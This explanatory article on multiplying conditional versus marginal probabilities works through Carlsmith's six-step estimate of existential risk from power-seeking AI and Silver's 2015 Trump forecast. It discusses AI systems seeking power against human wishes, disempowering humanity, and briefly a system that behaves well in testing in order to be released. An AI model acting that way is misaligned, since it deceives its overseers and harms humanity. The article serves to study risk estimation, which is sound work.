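# Marginal and conditional probabilities in step-by-step estimates of AI risk

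## The chain rule and Carlsmith's six-step argument

To estimate a risk step by step, a person splits one hard question into smaller ones, gives a probability for each and multiplies the probabilities. Safety engineers have long worked this way, and so do many people who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). They ask how likely it is that developers will be able to build a dangerous kind of system by some date, then that anyone will have reason to build it, then that it will escape human control, and so on up to the disaster.

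By the chain rule of probability, multiplying the numbers for the steps gives the exact probability of the disaster if each number is a conditional probability. This is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have come true. It is easy to use a different number by accident, such as the step's marginal probability (its probability with nothing assumed about the other steps), and the product is then no longer the probability of the disaster.

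Much of the evidence on how people handle this condition concerns a single argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split the case for worry about AI into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Reviewers and forecasters later gave their own probabilities for his steps.

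### Marginal, conditional, joint and cumulative

A commuter takes a bus to the station and then a train. It rains on 30 of 100 working mornings. The bus runs late on 15 of the rainy mornings and 7 of the 70 dry ones, so it runs late on 22 mornings in all.

The marginal probability of a late bus is 22%: 22 mornings out of 100, whatever the weather. (People also call it the unconditional probability. The word "marginal" comes from tables of counts, where the totals stand in the margins.) The conditional probability of a late bus given rain is 50%. To find it, throw away the dry mornings and see how often the bus runs late on the 30 that remain. The joint probability of rain and a late bus is 15%, because both happen on 15 mornings out of the full 100. With a vertical bar for "given", the definition of conditional probability ties the joint and conditional figures together:

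P(late | rain) = P(rain and late) / P(rain) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50

On 12 of the 15 mornings with both rain and a late bus, the commuter misses the train. Rain, a late bus and a missed train form a chain of three steps. The cumulative probability of each step is the joint probability of that step and all the steps before it, which here gives 30%, 15% and 12%. Cumulative probabilities can stay level or fall along the chain but never rise, because a further step can rule out mornings but cannot add any.

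The marginal probability of a late bus is also the average of its two conditional probabilities, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22. This is the law of total probability. We can use it to calculate the marginal probability of a step if we know how likely the step is both when the earlier steps hold and when they fail.

A marginal probability for a step in an argument about AI is conditional on everything the estimator knows about the world, but not on the other steps. In their probability textbook, Blitzstein and Hwang treat every probability as conditional on background knowledge that the notation usually leaves out. Their example is the probability of rain, which depends on which past days one counts, such as only those in autumn or only those on record for the exact location.

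### The chain rule

Multiply both sides of the definition by P(rain) and the chain rule for two steps appears:

P(rain and late) = P(rain) × P(late | rain) = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

For a third step, treat "rain and late" as a single event and apply the same formula again:

P(rain and late and missed) = P(rain) × P(late | rain) × P(missed | rain and late) = 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12

Nothing stops the procedure at three. For six steps, S1 to S6, it gives

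P(S1 and … and S6) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × P(S4 | S1, S2, S3) × P(S5 | S1, …, S4) × P(S6 | S1, …, S5)

The chain rule works because every factor after the first is a cumulative probability divided by the one before it. When we multiply the factors, everything cancels except the last cumulative probability, which is the probability that all the steps hold.

The derivation does not assume independence. Two events are independent when supposing that one occurs leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Their marginal and conditional probabilities are then equal, so a person can multiply either one. Rain and late buses are not independent, but the chain rule still holds for them because the 50% already takes the dependence into account.

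The order of the steps doesn't affect the result either. Blitzstein and Hwang call the rule "n! theorems in one", since n events have n! orderings and the product is the same for each; six steps have 720. The individual numbers do change with the order. If the bus comes first, the factors are 0.22 for a late bus and 15/22, or about 0.68, for rain given a late bus, instead of the earlier 0.30 and 0.50. Both pairs multiply to 0.15. A step's number therefore has a meaning only at its place in a particular list, and if two people order the same steps differently, their numbers may not match step by step.

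Some orders are much more useful than others. An argument about AI normally runs in rough order of time, from what developers can build to what happens afterwards, because people find it easier to judge how likely a consequence is when they assume its cause. If the chain ran backwards, the first number would be the probability that AI systems cause the final catastrophe, which is nearly what the argument is meant to estimate.

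### The six steps

Carlsmith asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against human wishes cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He focused on what he called APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those objectives.

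Step one is that building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible by 2070. Carlsmith gave this 65%, based on a forecast of AI progress that he did not defend in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own. Step two is that there are strong incentives to build them, which he put at 80%. Planning and awareness seemed useful to him for much of the work people want from AI, and he left 20% for the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do that work just as well.

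Step three is that aligned APS systems are much harder to develop than ones that would seek power but still look attractive enough to deploy. A system is aligned here if it does not seek power in unintended ways on any input it receives in use. The step compares two difficulties, so it can fail either because alignment turns out to be manageable or because dangerous systems are detected in testing and nobody wants them. Carlsmith gave the step a probability of 40% and was openly unsure about both halves of the comparison.

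Step four is that some deployed APS systems seek power and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gave this 65%. Two considerations lowered his estimate: people would probably have had warnings from smaller failures, and everyone has a strong interest in avoiding mistakes on such a scale. The number of actors and how much they differ in caution raised it. Step five, at 40%, is that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. That is far worse than $1 trillion of damage, which he equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Step six is that the disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. He gave it 95% and said he had not thought about it very much.

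After every step but the first, Carlsmith wrote a bar and the numbers of the earlier steps, so step four ends with "| (1)–(3)". The bar means the same as in P(late | rain), so the reader should suppose that steps one, two and three are all true before judging step four. Readers can easily miss it, partly because it comes at the end of a sentence that makes sense without it, where it looks like part of the claim or a cross-reference. Blitzstein and Hwang warn that the condition belongs to the probability, and that "A given E" is not an event of its own.

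Since the numbers are conditional in the required way, he could multiply them:

| Step | Probability given all earlier steps | Cumulative probability | Probability lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 35 points |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13 points |
| 3. Alignment much harder than building attractive misaligned systems | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2 points |
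| 4. High-impact power-seeking after deployment | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3 points |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1 points |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3 points |

The last column adds up to about 95%, the chance that at least one step fails. Steps one and three account for about two thirds of that total. Step five has the same 40% probability as step three but removes only about a quarter as much, because little probability remains by then.

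The 5% is the probability that all six steps come true, and a catastrophe could happen without all of them. In replies to readers beneath *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith explained that practically any such catastrophe would involve steps four to six, so the steps it could skip are mainly two and three. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive to do so, or deploy a dangerous one by accident although it never looked attractive. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. In the report he treated the product as a lower bound and said he would raise it by perhaps a percentage point or two. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

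### The revision of 2022

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he left the six numbers behind the original 5% unchanged. Two months earlier, in a talk he posted as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he had said that he gave higher numbers "especially for premises two through five" but had not settled on exact values. He has not published a breakdown of the later estimate.

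Modest increases in four of the six probabilities are enough to raise the product from about 5% to about 10%. If steps one and six stay the same and each of the four middle probabilities is multiplied by about 1.18, 80% becomes 94%, 65% becomes 77%, and the two 40% estimates become 47%. These figures are only an illustration, not Carlsmith's revised numbers.

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained why his earlier estimate had come to look wrong to him. His check amounts to using the chain rule in reverse. Dividing the final 5.1% by the 65% for step one gives the probability of catastrophe if APS systems are feasible, which is just under 8%. His six numbers therefore implied that he was about 92% confident things would turn out all right if such systems were feasible. But when he imagined facing a machine that outstrips people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "More than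 8% scared". He acknowledged that new evidence since 2021 might explain part of the change, but thought it just as possible that he had been wrong the first time.

### One step, several numbers

A careful person could give several different probabilities for step four, depending on which earlier steps they suppose are true. Carlsmith gives it a 65% chance if steps one to three are all true. He remarked that supposing steps two and three makes its probability go "up a lot", but did not say what it was before. Calculating the other probabilities requires assumptions about the worlds in which an earlier step fails. Suppose that if APS systems are feasible but step two or step three is false, the trillion-dollar damage still has a 5% chance, through accidents or curiosity of the kind he described. If the systems are not feasible by 2070, the chance is zero. The other probabilities then follow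 from the law of total probability.

| What the person has in mind | Kind of probability | Figure for step four |
|---|---|---|
| Steps one, two and three are true | Conditional | 65% |
| Steps one and two are true | Partly conditional | 29% |
| Step one is true | Partly conditional | 24% |
| No supposition about the other steps | Marginal | 16% |
| Steps one to four all come true | Cumulative | 13.5% |

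A partly conditional probability assumes some of the earlier steps but not others. In the appendix to the report, Carlsmith recast his argument in three steps and dropped the one about incentives. He gave the alignment step 35% there, compared with 40% in the longer version, and explained in a footnote that without strong incentives fewer dangerous systems would look attractive to deploy. The 35% is fully conditional and correct in the three-step chain, but in the six-step chain it would be only partly conditional and slightly too low. If strong incentives have an 80% chance, and the alignment step has a 40% chance with them and 35% overall, then it must have a 15% chance without them.

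The marginal and cumulative figures for step four are close because step four can be true only if step one is, since deployed APS systems cannot do damage unless someone can build them. If step four also required steps two and three, with no accidents and no curious scientists, its marginal probability would be 13.5% too. On the assumptions here, 16% is the right answer to how likely the fourth claim, taken on its own, is to come true by 2070. It is the wrong number to multiply by the 65%, 80% and 40% for the earlier steps, because doubts about those steps have already lowered it.

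## How a marginal estimate changes the final figure

Suppose the commuter estimates the probability that it rains and the bus runs late by multiplying 30% for rain by 22% for a late bus. The result is 6.6%, although both happen on 15 mornings out of 100. The commuter has used the marginal probability of a late bus, 22%, where the chain rule requires the conditional probability of a late bus given rain, 50%. Since 22 is 44% of 50 and the rest of the calculation is correct, the answer is 44% of what it should be.

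The same thing happens in a chain of any length. If a person gives the marginal probability for step four and the right conditional probability for every other step, the slip multiplies the final figure by

error factor = P(S4) / P(S4 | S1, S2, S3)

The factor for any other step is likewise its marginal probability divided by its conditional probability. A factor below 1 makes the risk estimate too low, and a factor above 1 makes it too high. The first step has no earlier steps to condition on, so its factor is always 1. If the person uses marginal probabilities in place of conditional ones at several steps, the factors multiply, and a factor of 0.5 at one step can cancel a factor of 2 at another. The total can therefore be plausible even if the person didn't condition correctly.

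Both probabilities in the fraction are the same person's estimates, so the factor measures how far the final figure departs from what that person believes. It doesn't measure how well that person judged the conditional probabilities.

The size of the factor depends on three numbers. Call q the probability that all the earlier steps hold, c the probability of the step if they do, and d the probability of the step if at least one of them fails. By the law of total probability, the marginal probability of the step is q × c + (1 − q) × d. Dividing by c gives

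error factor = q + (1 − q) × d/c

For the late bus, the factor is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.44, as before. If d equals c, the step is independent of the earlier ones and the factor is 1. As d falls towards zero, the factor falls towards q, and if d is larger than c, the factor is above 1. A person who multiplies conditional probabilities never needs d, so an argument in steps normally leaves it out. To work out how a marginal answer changes the total, we have to know or guess d.

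### Nested steps

Sometimes a step cannot come true unless all the earlier ones do, which makes d zero. The marginal probability of such a nested step is the same as its cumulative probability. Carlsmith's last two steps are nested in step four because step five is about how far the power-seeking in step four grows and step six is about "this disempowerment".

A marginal answer to a nested step counts doubt about earlier steps twice. Suppose for now that all six of Carlsmith's steps are nested, and that a person agrees with all six of his numbers. Asked how likely AI systems are to disempower humanity by 2070, this person should answer 5.4%. That figure is low largely because of doubt about earlier steps, such as whether APS systems will be feasible or whether alignment will be so hard. If the person enters 5.4% for step five, multiplying by the numbers for steps one to four counts those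 doubts again. Those four numbers multiply to 13.5%, so the final figure is 13.5% of what it should be, or 0.7% instead of 5.1%.

The next table gives the multiplied estimate (the product of a person's numbers for the steps) after a slip at each step.

| Where the person slips | Conditional probability | Marginal probability if all steps are nested | Error factor | Multiplied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
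| Nowhere | – | – | 1 | 5.1% |
| Step 2 only | 80% | 52% | 0.65 | 3.3% |
| Step 3 only | 40% | 20.8% | 0.52 | 2.7% |
| Step 4 only | 65% | 13.5% | 0.21 | 1.1% |
| Step 5 only | 40% | 5.4% | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| Step 6 only | 95% | 5.1% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Steps 2 to 6 | – | – | 0.0005 | 0.0026% |

With nested steps, the error factor is q, the probability that all the earlier steps hold, however likely the step itself is. Carlsmith thought step six nearly certain given the earlier steps, so as a conditional probability it lowers the total by only 0.3 percentage points. A marginal estimate causes a larger error there than at any other step, because the earlier steps have already reduced the probability by almost 95%, and the marginal estimate applies that reduction again.

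Slips at every step give 0.0026%, which is about 1 in 38,000 where the person's beliefs imply about 1 in 19. In this product the doubt about step one enters six times, once through each number, the doubt about step two enters five times, and so on down to step six, which enters once:

0.65⁶ × 0.80⁵ × 0.40⁴ × 0.65³ × 0.40² × 0.95 = 0.000026

Marginal probabilities also make an estimate harder to revise or borrow. If a reader raises Carlsmith's step one from 65% to 80% but accepts his other five numbers, the total goes from 5.1% to 6.3%. Those five can stay the same because they are conditional probabilities, which already assume step one is true. If they were marginal, all five would need to change, because each would depend partly on how likely step one is.

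Full nesting is a limiting case, and Carlsmith's steps are only partly nested. Curiosity or accidents could bring about the later steps without steps two and three, and he adds in a footnote that systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. If the 16% marginal probability calculated earlier for step four were mistakenly used in place of the conditional one, the final figure would be 1.2%, compared with 1.1% under full nesting. For step six, the marginal probability can be taken from Carlsmith's own figures. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his six steps, which makes it 6% or 7%, and the same mistake would give a final figure between 0.3% and 0.4%. Full nesting therefore exaggerates the error only a little for the late steps, but it describes step three less well.

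### Steps that can come true without the earlier ones

Aligned APS systems could be harder to build than misaligned ones whether or not there are strong incentives to build APS systems, so d is not zero. Carlsmith gives step three 35% in his three-step version and 40% in the full chain. As calculated earlier, these figures imply that d, the probability of step three if APS systems are feasible but incentives are weak, is 15%.

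If someone mistakenly puts the 35% into the six-step chain, the total is multiplied by 0.35/0.40, or 0.875, and falls from 5.1% to 4.5%. The effect is small mainly because step two was likely. Leaving out a condition that has an 80% chance of being true can lower the total by at most a fifth, even if the later step would be impossible without it.

The 15% estimate for d is much less certain than the 4.5% total. Carlsmith gave all his probabilities in round numbers. If by 35% he meant anything from 32.5% to 37.5%, d could be between 2.5% and 27.5%, but the total would only vary between 4.2% and 4.8%. Small differences between two rounded probabilities give a poor estimate of d, but they can still show that a particular mistake has little effect on the total.

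The 35% is still partly conditional, since it assumes that APS systems are feasible. The marginal probability of step three also depends on how likely the step is if they aren't, and people can read the step differently in that case. One reader might say that the claim is false if nobody can build such systems by 2070, because there is nothing to compare. The marginal probability is then 65% of 35%, or about 23%, and mistakenly using it in place of the conditional probability lowers the total to 2.9%. Another reader might say that aligned systems would be harder to build whether the technology arrives in 2060 or 2090. The marginal probability is then 35%, and the same mistake gives a total of 4.5%. Two people who agree on every conditional probability can therefore give different marginal ones, because the wording of a step doesn't settle whether it is true when an earlier step fails.

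We can redo the calculation for slips at every step without assuming full nesting. We keep the earlier assumption of a 5% chance of trillion-dollar damage when APS systems are feasible but step two or step three fails. We also assume that this damage becomes a catastrophe as often as it does in the main chain, and we use the first reader's view of step three. The marginal probabilities of the six steps are then about 65%, 52%, 23%, 16%, 6.3% and 6%. Their product is 0.0045%, which is higher than the 0.0026% for fully nested steps but still more than a thousand times too low.

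Steps can also depend on each other because they share a cause, even if they have no logical link. Engineers meet this problem in fault trees, diagrams that break a system's failure down into combinations of smaller failures. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reviews ways to handle such dependence and warns against habitually assuming independence. One of its examples is an explosion that needs both a fuel spill in a closed space and a spark. If a fire, a flood or a bad batch of parts can cause several failures at once, multiplying their marginal probabilities gives too low a figure. The paper notes that common causes can often outweigh random hardware failures in practice.

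Even weak dependence between steps can matter. Ferson and colleagues take two events with marginal probabilities of 29% and 22%. If the events are independent (a correlation of 0), the probability of both is 6.4%. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 10.1%, so multiplying the marginal probabilities gives less than two thirds of the correct figure. This error comes from one multiplication, and it can compound over the five in a six-step argument.

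Carlsmith's steps have common causes too. He gave pessimism about international coordination as one reason for worrying about step four. A world too badly coordinated to prevent a trillion dollars of damage would probably also be worse at stopping it from spreading, which is step five. The conditional probability for step five should already reflect this, because it covers only worlds where the damage has happened, and whatever allowed it is probably still there. A marginal probability for step five also includes better-run worlds where the problem never arose.

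### When a marginal answer overstates the risk

In all these cases an earlier step makes the later one more likely, so the marginal probability is too low. Other earlier steps make a later one less likely, as in the example that opens Carlsmith's discussion of deployment. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to avoid flying rather than die in crashes all the time. Likewise, if nobody can give cleaning robots the right objectives, companies will probably struggle to sell them, and the robots will do little harm.

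Suppose an argument has one step in which alignment proves hard and developers know it, and a next step in which they deploy powerful systems widely all the same. The first has a 40% chance. If it is true, developers become cautious and the chance of wide deployment is 30%; if it is false, the chance is 80%. The marginal probability of wide deployment is then

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.60

The probability that both steps come true is 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%. Multiplying 0.40 by the marginal 60% instead gives 24%, twice as much. Most of that 60% comes from worlds where developers deploy widely because alignment turned out to be easy, and those worlds don't contribute to the risk being estimated.

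Whether a marginal estimate makes the final figure too high or too low depends largely on whether developers can see the problem. Visible problems cost money and frighten people, which gives developers a reason to hold back. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A system that behaves well in testing in order to be released would give developers no such reason. Some developers might also go ahead despite visible problems, for profit or to keep up with a competitor.

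Carlsmith built most of this into the wording of step three, which requires dangerous systems that are at least superficially attractive to deploy. The step can be true even if the people deciding whether to deploy the systems don't know they are dangerous, and it mostly excludes cases where everyone sees the problem and stays away. Supposing step three therefore makes harmful deployment more likely, which is why he thought step four was much more probable given steps two and three. If the step were just "alignment is hard", supposing it could make the next step more or less likely, and a reader would need to know how the writer expected developers to react.

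Ferson and colleagues give an engineering example of negative dependence, in which one of two backup safety systems always switches on first in response to a particular kind of problem. That system gets the wear while the other stays in better condition, so the probability that both fail together may be lower than the product of their separate failure rates.

A marginal estimate can overstate the risk by a smaller factor than it can understate it, at least for a step that is likely once the earlier ones hold. The marginal probability of a step can't exceed 100%, and it gets near that only if the step is almost certain whenever an earlier one fails. For step four, where q is 20.8% and c is 65%, the formula gives an error factor between 0.21 and 1.43, so a single marginal answer could change Carlsmith's 5.1% to anything from 1.1% to 7.3%. The top of this range is unrealistic, because it would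 require trillion-dollar damage from APS systems to be certain in every world where one of the first three steps fails, including worlds where nobody can build them. The possible overstatement is larger for a step with a lower conditional probability. For step three, the largest possible factor is 1.72, which would make the total 8.8%.

### What marginal probabilities establish by themselves

Someone may have only the marginal probabilities, with no idea of how the steps depend on each other. These still set limits on the answer, the Fréchet bounds, which carry the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. He proved in 1935 that they are the tightest limits possible without information about dependence, though George Boole had found at least part of the result by 1854. For n steps with marginal probabilities p1 to pn, the probability that all of them come true is

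- at most the smallest of the n probabilities
- at least p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1), or zero if this is negative.

The upper limit holds because all the steps can come true only if the least likely one does. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances of failure, so the chance that none fails is at least 100% minus that sum. Kreinovich and Baral (2016), in *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic*, illustrate the range with two events that each have a probability of 50%. The probability of both is 50% if the events always occur together, 25% if they are independent, and zero if each occurs exactly when the other does not. They also point out that every value between the limits is possible, however many events there are.

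If we read Carlsmith's six numbers as marginal probabilities, the probability that all six steps hold can be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It can't exceed the smallest number, which is 40%. It can be zero because the six chances of failure add up to 215%, and once that total reaches 100%, it is possible that at least one step always fails. For example, if there are 100 equally likely worlds, steps three and five could hold in worlds 1 to 40, steps one and four in worlds 1 to 65, step two in worlds 1 to 80 and step six in worlds 1 to 95. All six would then hold together in 40 worlds. If step five instead held in worlds 61 to 100, its probability would still be 40%, but it would never hold in the same world as step three, so the probability of all six would be zero.

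(In sensitivity tests, Carlsmith himself got results between about 1% and 40%. The match with the upper limit is a coincidence. He varied the six numbers, whereas the Fréchet bounds keep the numbers fixed and vary how the steps depend on each other.)

The lower limit is above zero only when the separate chances of failure add up to less than 100%, so in a long argument every step has to be very likely. Six steps at 90% each give a range from 40% to 90%, and multiplying them gives 53%. With rare events, multiplication can be off by a much larger factor. For two events with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, Ferson and colleagues find that the chance of both lies between 0 and 0.001. The product, 0.000002, is 1/500 of the upper limit.

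The limits are this wide because a list of marginal probabilities contains so little information. Six steps that can each be true or false make 64 possible combinations, and it takes 63 numbers to give the probability of every one. Six marginal probabilities do not determine most of these. The chain rule also uses just six numbers, but they are enough to give the probability of one combination, the one in which every step is true.

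The meaning of the steps often narrows the range of possible final figures. Since step six cannot be true unless step five is, a marginal probability of 40% for step five and 95% for step six would be inconsistent. In a chain of nested steps, marginal probabilities can only stay level or fall. The last one is the final figure, because the last step comes true only when all the others have. Even with partial nesting, the upper limit can be a good guide. In the example where the marginal probabilities were 65%, 52%, 23%, 16%, 6.3% and 6%, the upper limit is 6%, close to the correct 5.1%, while multiplying them gave 0.0045%.

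Knowing the direction of the dependence also helps. Ferson and colleagues give tighter limits for two events known to be positively dependent, which means at least as likely to occur together as independent events would be. The product of the marginal probabilities is then the lowest possible value for the probability that both occur, and for negatively dependent events it is the highest. The chain rule extends this to longer arguments. If every step is at least as likely given the earlier steps as it is by itself, the product of the marginal probabilities cannot be too high. For six marginal probabilities equal to Carlsmith's numbers, the range would shrink from 0–40% to 5.1–40%.

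In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of a series of events that they thought necessary for transformative artificial general intelligence and arrived at 0.4%. They suggest that readers who think some of the events are so closely correlated that they practically coincide can keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%, which amounts to using the upper Fréchet limit. Their example is progress in manufacturing robot bodies and in silicon computation. This method gives the right answer if either all of these events happen or none do, and too high an answer if they are only somewhat correlated. It works best on marginal probabilities. A probability that is already conditional on the other events should include the correlation, so a reader who finds it too low should just raise it.

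The same list of estimates can give very different final figures depending on whether we read them as conditional or marginal. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticised a forecast of the 2016 Republican primaries by Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the nomination and gave each a 50% chance. If these are conditional probabilities, Trump's chance was 1.6%. If they are marginal probabilities of nested stages, it was 50%, because the last stage alone gives the answer. When Trump had passed four of the six, the original numbers left him with a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate at the start might have been reasonable, and his first objection was that forecasters should multiply conditional rather than absolute probabilities. But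 we can't tell from the market price which mistake Silver made. He may have meant every 50% as conditional and still not raised the later ones enough for a candidate who had already survived four stages.

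## Supposing that an unlikely earlier step came true

It is easy to agree to suppose that Trump has passed four stages, or that alignment has turned out to be hard, but harder to work out what else would probably be true in that case, especially for someone who thought the event very unlikely. Carlsmith put this problem first in his list of biases that might distort a many-step argument. People may find it difficult to imagine "updating" on the earlier premises, which means revising their other beliefs in light of them, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

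### Two views of alignment

In an invented example, a forecaster gives 99% probability to the view that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem. On that view, there is a 0.1% chance that alignment turns out to be hard and, if it does, a 0.5% chance that AI systems disempower humanity. She gives the remaining 1% to a rival view, on which those two chances are 60% and 50%.

In 100,000 imagined worlds divided in these proportions, the ordinary view holds in 99,000, and alignment is hard in 99 of those. The rival view holds in the other 1,000, and alignment is hard in 600 of those. Alignment is therefore hard in 699 worlds, and the rival view holds in 86% of them. About 300 of the 699 end in disempowerment, so the probability of disempowerment given hard alignment is about 43%.

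Now someone asks the forecaster how likely disempowerment is if alignment is hard. She averages the 0.5% and the 50% using her original weights of 99 to 1, which gives about 1%. Multiplying this by the 0.7% chance of hard alignment gives 0.007%, about 43 times smaller than the 0.3% that her own beliefs imply.

Her mistake was to stay 99% confident in a view on which hard alignment had a one-in-a-thousand chance, even after supposing that alignment was hard. She did not simply use a marginal probability, since both figures she averaged were conditional on hard alignment. She thought disempowerment unlikely because she expected engineers to find and fix faults. If alignment has turned out to be hard, that expectation has already failed once, and she is still relying on it.

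Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision she should have made. Hard alignment is 600 times as likely on the rival view as on the ordinary one, so supposing it multiplies the odds on the rival view by 600, from 1:99 to about 6:1. The result depends heavily on the 0.1% chance of hard alignment on the ordinary view, and few people could say whether their chance of being wrong about something like this is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. If the chance of hard alignment on the ordinary view were 1%, the revised probability of disempowerment would be 19%. If it were 5%, the revised probability would be 6%.

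The mistake matters much less when the earlier step is not very surprising. Suppose the forecaster gives the rival view a weight of 30%. The chance of hard alignment is 20% on the ordinary view and 70% on the rival one, and the chance of disempowerment given hard alignment is 20% and 60% respectively. Hard alignment then has a 35% chance overall, which is close to Carlsmith's figure. Given hard alignment, the forecaster should put disempowerment at 44%. If she doesn't revise the weights of the two views, she puts it at 32%, and her product is about a quarter too low.

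Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave similar advice in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. When people are competently trying to achieve something, he wrote, most of the uncertainty is about how hard and how effectively they are trying, and that affects every step. A forecaster who misses this will consistently give probabilities that are too low, and would do better to reason about this common cause directly. But he also thought that most events as specific as an AI takeover don't happen, and that the usual argument for expecting one needs several separate things to be true.

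### Trump's six stages

Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" in August 2015. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one. In late March 2016, when Trump had passed four, the markets put his chance of winning the nomination at about 75%, three times the 25% that Silver's numbers implied.

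The market price doesn't show that Silver's total of 1.6% was too low in August. If Trump had a 75% chance of passing the last two stages once he had passed the first four, a 1.6% total implies a 2% chance of passing those four, or about 38% at each. The objection on Arbital is only to the claim that Trump would still have had at best a 50% chance at each remaining stage after passing the first four.

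A forecaster unsure between two views of Trump would have had to give the later stages higher probabilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that he is a fad with a 40% chance of getting through each stage, and a 20% chance that he is a strong candidate with a 90% chance of getting through each. He then has a 50% chance of getting through the first stage, the same as Silver's estimate.

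| Stage | Chance that he is a strong candidate if he gets this far | Chance of passing this stage | Cumulative probability | Cumulative probability at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% | 15% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% | 13% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% | 11% | 1.6% |

After four stages this forecaster gives Trump a 72% chance of the nomination, close to the market price. The numbers rise only because each success makes it less likely that he is a fad, not because passing one stage makes the next easier. Many other pairs of views would fit as well, so the table doesn't establish what Silver ought to have believed, but it shows that 50% at the first stage and about 75% after the fourth can come from one consistent set of beliefs. Silver later suggested 10–12% as a better starting figure, which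 Sam Wang, who ran a poll-analysis site at Princeton, discussed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016).

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky described two possible errors. Silver may have pictured the Trump of August trying to collect delegates in the spring, without supposing that he had already passed the first four stages. Yudkowsky thought this was probably what happened. But a forecaster can also suppose the four wins and still revise too little, because people who only imagine a surprise don't realise how much it would change their minds if it happened. He guessed, without experimental evidence, that this was due to "some sort of reverse hindsight bias".

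Silver's later figures roughly show how he reacted as Trump succeeded. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes them as 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12–13% in early January. Iowa did not vote until February, so Trump had passed two stages at most by early January, and Silver's August estimates for the remaining stages implied a chance of about 6%. His January figure was twice that, which suggests that he had raised his opinion of Trump's chances in the later stages, although polls and other news could also explain the change. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he still added a note to the August article in December warning that the "most difficult hurdles" lay ahead.

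Other accounts of the failure don't mention conditioning. Silver mostly blamed the lack of a statistical model. His early figures were "subjective odds" expressed as percentages, as Fortune (2016) reported, and he thought there was too little history to build a model on, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, blamed motivated reasoning, arguing that the FiveThirtyEight writers disliked Trump and resisted the evidence that he was winning. He also criticised pundits for treating the political science theory that the party decides its nominee as settled fact.

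These accounts are compatible with Yudkowsky's. If Silver based his numbers on the theory that the party decides, the last two depended on it as much as the first four. Each stage that Trump passed against the party's wishes was evidence against that theory. A forecaster who supposed four such wins but still relied on the theory for the last two stages would have made the mistake in the two-view example.

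One nomination is weak evidence about a forecasting method. Trump's victory was three times as likely under the market's 75% estimate as under Silver's 25%, so it favours the market's estimate by only three to one. But Business Insider quoted Silver as writing in May 2016, "We didn't just get unlucky."

Comparing his August numbers with the March price is also slightly unfair. By March people knew how Trump had won, against whom and by how much, whereas in August a forecaster could only suppose that he would win somehow. A conditional probability given in advance should match what the forecaster would say later, averaged over all the ways the condition could come true, so a single later figure can fall well above or below it. To show that people revise too little when they suppose things, a researcher would have to record many conditional probabilities, wait for the conditions to come true,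 ask the same people again and find that their answers had risen on average. Carlsmith's 2022 revision can't count as such a comparison, because he did not restate his six numbers.

### What the name covers

Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" is the whole pattern of listing stages, giving each a probability, multiplying and ending up with a small number. He had earlier named it the Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy. He thought that people made this mistake while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy, which is the error of thinking a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

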